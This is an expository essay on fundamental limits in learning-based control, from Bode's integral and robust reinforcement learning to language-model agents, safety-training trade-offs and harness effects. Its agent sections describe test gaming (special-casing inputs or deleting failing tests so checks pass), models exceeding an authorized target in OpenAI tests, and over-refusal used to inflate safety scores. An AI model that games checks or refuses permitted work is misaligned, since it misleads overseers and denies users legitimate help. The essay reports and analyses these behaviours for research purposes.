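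Their first example is such a chain with n states. The input enters at the far end, and each link passes on only a fraction μ of what it receives. The first state keeps its value unless something changes it, and noise disturbs only this state. The last link, which leads to the first state, has an unknown sign. The controller must learn this sign to push the first state in the right direction and stabilize it. But its inputs have shrunk to a fraction μⁿ⁻¹ of their original size when they reach the last link, and the noise masks their effect.

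If the inputs have an average energy of σ², the number of samples N must satisfy

Nσ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^{2κ−2} ((1−μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With μ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, a chain of ten states requires about 250,000 samples and a chain of twenty requires about 260 billion. Inputs with 100 times the energy would cut these numbers by a factor of 100.

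In this example the noise reaches only one state, and Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether noise in every state would make the problem easier. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that it does not always do so. For some plants, noise excites every mode and makes identification easy, but the number of samples needed for stabilization still grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper traces this to the difficulty of finding one controller that stabilizes several similar plants. Tsiamis and Pappas had earlier shown, in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021), that identification can also take exponentially many samples for some classes of plants.

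Tsiamis and colleagues also studied regret, here the extra cost over T steps compared with a controller that knows the plant. For large T, the worst-case regret is at least

2^{(κ−1)/2} √T / (4√n).

The bound is about 40√T with 21 states and an index of 20, and about 29,000√T with 41 states and an index of 40. The example behind it is a chain of integrators, which accumulates any exploratory input into ever larger movements. Learning is hard here because any exploration badly degrades performance, whereas in the first chain it was hard because inputs hardly reached the important state.

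If the links in the chain aren't too weak, both costs are at most exponential in κ. They grow at most polynomially with the number of states if κ grows at most logarithmically with it.

These limits on learning are separate from Bode's limit. In the first chain, the largest eigenvalue is 1, so the sum over unstable poles is zero, yet learning can take billions of samples. The plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + bu(k) + w(k), with b equal to 1 or −1, has a sum of one bit, but the adaptive controller described earlier learns the sign of b from a single excursion. The pole sum limits even a controller that knows the plant perfectly. Learning adds a further loss because the controller doesn't know the plant yet, and when regret grows like √T, the average loss per step shrinks to zero over time.

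### Optimal but fragile

A controller can learn its task almost perfectly and still fail when the plant changes slightly. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) demonstrated this on an example that John Doyle published in 1978 to show that optimal controllers can be fragile. The plant has two states, both eigenvalues are 1.1052, and the controller receives only one noisy measurement.

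Venkataraman and Seiler's learning algorithm searched over linear controllers with four parameters, without using a formula for the best one. It started from 30,000 random points and took 100 gradient steps from each. To save time, they calculated the objective function and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so sampling noise can't explain the result.

| | Optimal controller | Learned controller |
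|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Increase in plant gain that causes instability | 0.07% | 1.09% |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.331° |
| Disk margin | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

The disk margin measures tolerance to combined changes in gain and phase, and a value of 1 means no tolerance. The learned controller came within about 8 per cent of the optimal cost and was nearly as fragile as the optimal controller. An agent trained in a simulator could therefore destabilize the real machine, and one trained on one robot could fail on another from the same production line.

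Bode's integral doesn't distinguish these controllers from robust ones. Both controllers are stable, so log₂ |S| averages 0.29 bits in each loop, as it would with any stable linear controller of this plant. But the disk margins imply that |S| peaks at about 1,400 in the optimal loop and about 110 in the learned one. The objective is an average of squared signals under one noise model, so a narrow peak at a frequency where that noise has little effect adds almost nothing to it.

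To make the controller more robust, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied its output during training by a random factor between 1 − r and 1 + r. They tried values of r up to 0.4, with 20 training runs for each. On average, a larger r gave a larger disk margin and a higher cost. Adding more noise to the plant instead would have made the controller less robust, since the optimal controller's margins shrink as this noise grows. External noise doesn't train the controller to handle a plant that responds differently to its actions.

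On a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, the optimal controller had a disk margin of 1.009 and a cost of 0.0072. In 25 runs without perturbations, the learned controllers had margins from 1.013 to 1.31 and costs from 0.0075 to 0.0085. At least one of them was therefore far more robust than the optimal controller, with a cost at most 18 per cent higher. In both examples, an engineer can accept a higher cost to get a larger margin, but no theorem gives the increase in cost needed for a given increase in margin.

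### Robust Markov decision processes

Most reinforcement learning models the environment as a Markov decision process, which is more general than a linear plant. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step yields a reward. A robust Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with an uncertainty set around a nominal model, and a policy's score is its reward under the worst member of the set.

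Suppose a courier can make each delivery over a bridge or by a longer road. The courier always earns 8 by the road, but over the bridge earns 10 if it is open and nothing if it is closed. In the nominal model, the bridge is open with probability 0.95, so it is the better route, with average earnings of 9.5. But if that probability may be up to 0.4 lower, the worst-case average for the bridge is 5.5. A courier who takes the road with probability q averages 9.5 − 1.5q in the nominal model and 5.5 + 2.5q in the worst case.

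This is a trade-off curve, and a new sensor can move it. If a camera shows whether the bridge is open before the courier has to choose, the averages become 9.9 and 9.1, which are both better than any value of q can give.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) studies uncertainty sets that contain all transition probabilities within a given distance of the nominal ones. The worst-case cost rises with this distance until the set is large enough to allow the worst possible outcome. According to the paper, Xu and Mannor, among others, observed that robust policies can be too cautious because the framework ignores how likely each member of the set is. Xu and Mannor later added prior information about the probabilities and showed that the resulting problem can be reduced to an ordinary robust one.

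Robustness could also have a price in data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples from a simulator of the nominal model a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best one. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor, so that rewards matter over about H = 1/(1−γ) steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are:

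| Goal | Samples needed | With H = 100, relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the nominal model | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
| Best worst case, total-variation set of size σ | SAH² min{H, 1/σ}/ε² | 1/10 for σ = 0.1 |
| Best worst case, χ² set of size about 1 | SAH⁴/ε² | 100 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event. An adversary with a budget of σ = 0.1 can raise the agent's probability of moving to the worst state by 0.1 at every step, from any state. Differences between policies then matter for only about ten steps instead of 100, so the learner needs less data to compare them.

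The χ² divergence instead measures changes relative to the nominal probabilities, which lets the adversary magnify rare events. With a budget of 1, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01, so the learner has to estimate the probabilities of events it rarely sees. Requiring robustness can therefore reduce the number of samples needed or greatly increase it, depending on how distance is defined.

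### Errors in what the agent observes

The policy may also receive a wrong observation of the state. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) measures robustness by the reward that a policy loses when noise changes its observations. A policy that ignores its observations loses no reward to this noise. It resembles a feedback loop with T = 0, which passes on no measurement noise but doesn't reduce disturbances either.

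Whether a useful policy must give up some of this robustness depends on the reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, for any noise and any process in which the agent keeps returning to all states, some reward function makes every policy perfectly robust. Under another, the only robust policies are those whose action probabilities the noise leaves unchanged. Because robustness need not reduce reward, their algorithm looks for the most robust policy among those whose reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

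*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that accuracy and robustness conflict when a controller relies on a sensor, such as a camera, whose noise statistics it has learned from limited data. The estimator with the smallest error under the learned statistics tends to do badly when the real statistics differ.

For example, suppose a robot's position has variance 1 and its camera adds noise of variance 0.1 in training. The best estimate of the position is 0.91 times the reading, with a mean squared error of 0.09. If fog raises the noise variance to 1, the error becomes 0.83. Multiplying the reading by 0.5 instead gives errors of 0.28 in training and 0.50 in fog. No fixed multiplier minimizes the error in both conditions. If the robot can detect the fog and switch multipliers, its error is 0.09 in training and 0.50 in fog.

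Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, report a similar conflict in policies that imitate an expert. They limit the policy's Lipschitz constant, the most its action can change per unit change in the measurement. In simulations of a linear-quadratic problem and a mobile robot, greater robustness to measurement errors always reduced performance when measurements were accurate. They call this a "potential tradeoff" and don't claim to have proved it.

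The plant can reverse the effect of such a limit. Let the policy be u = −αy, where the measurement y differs from the state x by at most ζ.

- For the stable plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), measurement errors can push the state to 0.5ζ if α = 0.5, and have no effect if α = 0. A less sensitive policy is more robust, but it corrects real deviations more slowly.
- For the unstable plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), the state can reach 2ζ if α = 2 and 11ζ if α = 1.1, and it grows without bound if α is below 1. A less sensitive policy is worse on both counts.

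The next table classifies these results by the kind of limit they establish.

| Result | Kind of limit | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Average log gain of Doyle's plant, linear control | Identity | An unstable controller, which raises it |
| Entropy limit on a policy with stored weights | Lower bound | Information about the coming disturbances |
| Gradient error in Ziemann and colleagues | Lower bound | More data or stronger test inputs |
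| Samples and regret in Tsiamis and colleagues | Lower bounds | More actuators; for samples, also stronger inputs |
| Cost against margin in Venkataraman and Seiler | Trade-off curve | Extra measurements or another class of policies |
| Samples for robust learning in Shi and colleagues | Lower bounds | The shape and size of the uncertainty set |
| Nominal against worst-case reward | Trade-off curve | New actions or sensors |
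| Accuracy against robustness in perception | Trade-off curve | Detecting when the noise has changed |

The only identity is Bode's own, and it applies because the controllers in that example are linear.

### Reward, information and log error

Even a reward in logarithmic units doesn't produce a conservation law. *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient for Log-Growth Control* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies Ranade and Sahai's plant, which has an unpredictable actuator gain B. The agent applies u = Kx and tries to minimize the average of log |1 + BK|, the amount that control adds to the state's growth rate. If B is uniform between 1 and 3, K = −0.25 lowers the growth rate by 1.07 bits per step, and the best gain, about −0.42, lowers it by 2.59 bits. Changing K from −0.25 to the best value therefore improves the result by about 1.5 bits per step without a matching loss elsewhere. The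 entropy argument doesn't fix the total because the randomness multiplies the agent's action instead of adding to the output.

This gain is hard to learn because the ordinary estimate of the gradient has infinite variance at the best K. There, some value of B within its range makes 1 + BK zero, where the logarithm is minus infinity. Pan and colleagues cancel the divergent part by pairing each observed value of B with its mirror image on the other side of this point. Ten times the accuracy then takes roughly ten times the data if the distribution of B is known, or about 18 times if the agent has to estimate a distribution that is only twice differentiable.

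In most tasks, reward has no fixed relation to information. Suppose a robot faces two doors with a charger behind one of them. The reward is 10 for the right door and −10 for the wrong one, and looking first subtracts 1. One bit of information raises the expected reward from 0 to 9. If the door rewards are 100 and −100 instead, the same bit raises it from 0 to 99. By contrast, the capacity bound for preview gives each bit the same value in every task.

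In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) examine a theory in which an agent values each action by its expected reward plus the information it should yield. The theory doesn't specify how much reward a unit of information is worth, and they prove that no fixed rate works in general. After N tries of an action, the information from another try falls like 1/N, while the uncertainty about the action's value falls only like 1/√N. With a fixed rate, an agent can therefore stop choosing the best action after a few unlucky results and never return to it.

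Using a suitably scaled square root of the information gain solves this problem. When the reward stays the same, the corrected agent still has no better guarantee than Bayes-UCBVI, a standard method that explores according to its uncertainty about future reward. It has an advantage if an opponent sets each new goal after seeing the agent's data, because its estimates then hold for every possible goal.

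The additive disturbance is equally hard to find in a general Markov decision process, because the agent's action changes the probabilities of what happens next. One can always rewrite the process as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), v(k)), where v is random noise that the agent can't influence. But v enters through f, and the agent can choose actions for which v hardly matters, as the courier does by taking the road. If the process has finitely many states, as a board game or a warehouse grid does, the state can't grow without bound, so there is no unstable mode and no counterpart to the pole term in Bode's formula.

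## Language-model agents

A language-model agent also follows a policy, but it observes and acts through text. At each step the model reads its context, which holds the instructions and a record of earlier steps, and writes a command. A tool runs the command, and the output is added to the context. The software that assembles the context, runs the tools and decides when to stop is called the harness.

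### A software repair as a feedback loop

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails some of its tests. It reads the failures, edits a file and reruns the tests, repeating these steps until they all pass. The table is an attempt to identify the parts of a control loop in this task.

| Part of the loop | In the repair task | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The model and its harness | Natural |
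| Plant | The program and the machine that runs it | Natural, although the agent rewrites the program |
| Delay | One step between reading a result and testing the next edit | Natural |
| Error | The tests that still fail | Forced, because the number depends on which tests someone wrote |
| Disturbance | Changes from outside, such as a colleague's edits or a new library version | Forced, because many repair tasks have none |

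The bug is there from the start and doesn't change, so it corresponds to a plant that starts away from its target, not to a disturbance. If nothing arrives from outside, the disturbance is zero at every step, its entropy rate is minus infinity, and h(e) ≥ h(d) sets no limit. The delay only makes the fix take longer, since the bug stays the same while the agent thinks.

A maintenance task fits better. If colleagues keep changing the program, the agent can repair an unforeseen breakage only after it happens, so each one lasts at least one step. But this delay alone doesn't mean that repairing one kind of breakage faster makes another kind worse.

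Researchers have modeled language-model agents as feedback loops in several ways. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, treat the harness as the controller and the model as a random policy that it governs. They define control lag as the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault, such as a failed tool call, and the correction reaching the model. They call a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases. That definition is strict for software, where a sound repair may break several tests before they all pass. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) models agents with memory, learning and tools inside a feedback loop, but leaves more complete stability and performance guarantees to future work. Neither paper derives a counterpart of Bode's integral.

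The mapping is much easier when the agent controls a physical quantity. For example, a language model that reads a thermometer and sets a heater is a causal controller, so the entropy limit applies to it under the usual conditions.

### The premises in a world of text

Text consists of tokens from a finite list, so a limit on a text-based agent has to be based on counting possibilities instead of on differential entropy. Suppose one of 1,024 recent edits, all equally likely, introduced a bug, and each test run either passes or fails. After n runs, the agent has seen one of at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of results. It can therefore name the right edit with a probability of at most 2ⁿ/1,024, and needs at least ten runs to be certain.

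An agent that always tests the version halfway through the remaining edits needs exactly ten runs, while one that checks the edits in order may need about a thousand. Like Touchette and Lloyd's bound, the limit here only restricts what an agent can achieve with the information it gets, so the second agent can improve without getting worse at anything else.

The limit also depends on where the agent gets its information. An error message with a line number may identify the faulty edit at once. If training lets the model correctly give one edit a 50 per cent probability and divide the rest equally among the others, the uncertainty falls from 10 bits to 6. The agent can also search the documentation, ask the user or make the program print intermediate values.

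Additivity fails because the effect of an edit depends on the bug. Rewriting a shared function may clear 40 test failures if the function contains the bug, but none otherwise. The agent can also keep disturbances out by pinning a library to one version, so that later updates never reach the program. It may also be able to change the measurement by deleting the failing tests, which reduces the measured error to zero without repairing anything.

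A repair agent can also try several corrections on the same bug and keep the one that works, whereas a controller gets only one attempt at each gust. If each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the tests are reliable, five attempts raise the success rate to 83 per cent. The extra attempts take more computing time but don't worsen performance on other bugs.

### Side effects without further training

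Feedback can also lead an agent to cause harm even if its weights don't change. Suppose an agent's first edit fixes most of a program but leaves three tests failing. After reading the results, the agent adds special cases for those tests' inputs. The tests then pass, but the program now gives wrong answers for similar inputs that no test covers. Each result enters the context and influences the next edit, so this behaviour can develop within a single run.

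This resembles the waterbed effect because the measured error falls while an unmeasured one rises. But a test that covers the other inputs can expose the second error, and a proper repair removes both. In a linear loop, however, measuring more frequencies doesn't remove the amplification.

OpenAI tested for a related side effect by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond the authorized target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, while the newer, more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the comparison doesn't control for architecture, data or computation.

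### Controllability is a different question

Most work that applies control theory to language models concerns controllability, which is whether some input can bring a system to a desired state or output. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys this research and the use of language models to design controllers.

Controllability doesn't determine sensitivity. The plants x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) and x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) can both reach any state in one step, but with a stable linear controller, the average log gain is zero for the first and one bit for the second.

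*Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce it almost certainly within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested a narrower version on passages from Wikipedia and found that a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the correct next token over 97 per cent of the time. It also notes that an output can be reachable even if its initial probability is low.

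Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GENCTRL*, developed a test for whole conversations. Here the model is the plant and the user supplies the control inputs. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into N groups, such as ten ranges of a score.
2. Sample enough conversations from one opening that every group with a probability of at least p appears, with confidence 1 − δ. This takes at least ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − p) samples, and never fewer than N. With N = 10 and p = δ = 0.05, it takes 104.
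3. Repeat this for many openings and keep the outcomes that all of them reached.

In one experiment, three small models wrote stories with a requested level of formality, and another network scored each story's formality from 0 to 1. Each setting used 12,444 conversations, 204 from each of 61 openings. After each attempt, the user's reply stated the requested score and the score achieved. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the full range of scores within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57 per cent of it.

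Even with this feedback, the models often overshot the requested formality. Larger Qwen models reached more of the range, but with no examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the request by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. The guarantee applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts, so a rare prompt might still produce an outcome that the test didn't find.

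Garg's *A Control-Theoretic Account of Cognitive Effort in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) studied how training changes the effort needed to steer a model internally. Garg treated the network's layers as time steps and the list of numbers passed from one layer to the next as the state. Garg then fitted a linear map to each step and combined the maps into a controllability Gramian, a matrix that describes how easily inputs move the state in each direction. Moving the state one unit along a direction with eigenvalue λ takes an energy of at least 1/λ, so the minimum is 0.25 for an eigenvalue of 4 and 100 for an eigenvalue of 0.01.

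Garg compared a base model with three later stages: supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The minimum energy needed for steering within the network rose at every stage, and fewer directions remained easy to steer in. These results don't measure how a feedback loop responds to disturbances. The minimum energy also isn't a conserved total, since it rose with each stage.

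*Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies how much each component of a network controls the reward. It finds that a summation theorem, under which these shares would add up to a fixed total, doesn't hold in residual networks, where each layer adds its output to its input. For example, suppose the final output is (1 + a)(1 + b), where a and b are the strengths of two layers, and a layer's share is the percentage change in output when its strength increases by 1 per cent. The shares are a/(1 + a) and b/(1 + b), so their sum varies with the strengths. It is 1 if both strengths are 1, and 1.5 if both are 3.

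### Losses after safety training

The better evidence for a waterbed effect in language models comes from safety training, which can make a model worse at other things. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Training on the DirectRefusal dataset lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points for DeepSeek-32B and 14.64 points for LIMO. Training on a second dataset, SafeChain, lowered accuracy less but left the models less safe than DirectRefusal did.

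Each of these comparisons uses the same model before and after safety training, but the later version has had more data and computation. To separate the effect of safety training from ordinary forgetting, researchers would also need to train the model on unrelated text for the same number of steps.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that much of the loss in reasoning accuracy comes from the form of the safety data. Safety datasets usually contain answers written by people or other models. The researchers rewrote these answers to resemble the target model's own text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent on the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2 per cent on R1-ACT, while maintaining safety. The loss was also larger when the training text differed more from the model's own.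 If changing the data recovers accuracy without reducing safety, then a given gain in safety does not require a fixed loss of accuracy.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. It cites losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Merging models reduced these losses, but a small loss remained. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model, and as zero if there is no drop. Under this definition, experiments must determine whether safety training reduces reasoning performance.

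Safety can also conflict with helpfulness, because the easiest way to avoid harmful answers is to refuse more requests. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found this trade-off after watermarking, which adds hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-made. Some models refused too often, and others gave more unsafe answers. Generating four answers and choosing the best with a separate scoring model reduced both problems. This takes about four times the computation, so it doesn't show that both goals can be met with the original amount.

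### Evidence of joint improvement

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closest to testing for a fixed total. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that make other language models safer. In one experiment, three teams trained the same small model, Phi-4-mini, but each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, a set of prompts designed to get harmful answers.

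Refusing more requests was a quick way to raise a model's safety score. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, the rejected methods closed an average of 80.1 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6 per cent for the accepted ones. Some rejected models answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests, below the minimum of 58 per cent.

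The accepted methods improved scores on the benchmark their team was working on, but the gains hardly carried over to three other refusal benchmarks. For each team's best method, the average score on those three changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the total score across benchmarks were fixed, the gain on one should have produced a matching loss on the others.

Two larger experiments scored ten kinds of failure together, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and help with harmful projects. One experiment started from GLM-4-32B and the other from Qwen2.5-72B. In each, twelve agents with eight graphics processors each spent seven days searching. Language models questioned every trained version and rated its replies. Within each experiment, the training data and methods varied while the starting model and the agents' hardware stayed the same.

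Chen and colleagues found that 116 of the 340 versions of GLM-4-32B they scored, and 141 of the 227 versions of Qwen2.5-72B, improved on all ten failures. No positively weighted sum of the ten can therefore be fixed, because any such sum improves when all ten do.

The model did handle harmless requests worse. The next table compares the best GLM version that passed every check with the highest-scoring version overall, which failed because it refused too often.

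| | Original model | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined safety score | 0 | 21.61 | 48.02 |
| Gap closed on harmful help | 0% | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Gap closed on sycophancy | 0% | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Gap closed on child safety | 0% | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Over-refusal, from 1 (none) to 10 | 1.011 | 1.047 | 1.871 |

These numbers can also be used to test whether a weighted total that includes over-refusal stays fixed. The increase in over-refusal is about 24 times as large for the highest-scoring version as for the accepted one, and at least ten times as large even at the ends of the reported intervals, but no safety gain is more than 4.6 times as large. No set of positive weights can therefore make the safety gains balance the increase in over-refusal in both versions, so the trade-off between them isn't a conservation law on these scales.

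The four versions of Qwen2.5-72B with the highest safety scores also refused too much and did worse at grade-school arithmetic. Chen and colleagues stress that the best accepted scores are where the search happened to stop, not a demonstrated limit.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training OpenAI's models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of deciding whether to refuse a request. The reward penalizes unsafe answers according to their severity. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, OpenAI found that for requests that could serve good or bad purposes, safety improved, the remaining failures were less severe, and helpfulness rose substantially. The controlled experiments are better evidence about the method, since GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training.

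*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) provides a stricter comparison. It used reinforcement learning to correct a model that reasons in a language with little training text. The researchers set their success criteria in advance and trained a control version with the same data and number of steps but random rewards.

With real rewards, the share of answers with a formatting defect fell from 24.1 to 2.5 per cent, and leaks in the answer channel fell from 3.53 per cent to zero. The model matched the requested language as well as before. With random rewards, the two defect rates barely changed, at 22.1 and 3.61 per cent. The model, data and number of training steps were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the reward. But the comparison covers only a few measures, and performance could have fallen on a task that the researchers didn't test.

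### One model with two harnesses

Changing the harness can improve an agent without any training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. Its score measures how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

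The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. These two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the table compares the harnesses at equal settings.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
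| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why memory matters for these agents. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

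Astra's average score over these games rose by 36 points at the maximum setting, whereas a law that fixed the total score would have predicted no change. The cost fell by a third, whereas a law that exchanged score for cost would have predicted an increase. ARC Prize also found that, across all settings, runs with the provider's features were about 3.66 times faster.

The total could still be fixed if the model does worse on other tasks, such as ones where old reasoning misleads it. But someone would have to use the law to predict which tasks those are, and how large the loss is, before measuring them. A simpler explanation is that the standard harness discarded useful information.

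### An experiment that could find a conserved total

Existing studies mostly compare a few models or report only the best results. To look for a conserved total across task families, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about ten families in advance, such as programming, translation, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Fix the tests and the scoring.
2. Fix the starting model, the harness, the number of training examples and the computation for training and for each answer.
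3. Train several hundred versions with different data and objectives, including deliberately poor ones and some with random rewards. Repeat some runs with new random seeds to measure the noise.
4. In half of the versions, find the weighted sum of scores that varies least, using only positive weights.
5. Test whether the same sum stays constant in the other half, and repeat the experiment with a different starting model.

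The weights must be positive because two scores with a constant difference rise and fall together, so there is no trade-off between them. The families must also be distinct because otherwise the total can be constant by definition. For example, the shares of harmless requests that a model answers and refuses always add up to 100 per cent.

A negative correlation between two scores wouldn't be enough to show that their total is conserved. Suppose each score varies across versions with a standard deviation of 5 points. If their correlation is −0.5, their sum also has a standard deviation of 5 points. Even at −0.9, the sum varies by 2.2 points. With 2,500 questions per family and scores near 50 per cent, sampling noise alone would make the sum vary by about 1.4 points. A conserved total should vary by no more than this, plus the variation between random seeds.

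The poor versions matter because selection can create a false trade-off. If two abilities are unrelated but a developer releases only the models with the highest combined score, released models that are weak in one will tend to be strong in the other.

If a total passed these tests, the researcher could change the harness, the tools or the amount of computation. Bode's formula gives the new total when the unstable poles change. A comparable law for agents would have to predict how much the total rises when, for example, the harness stops discarding the model's reasoning.
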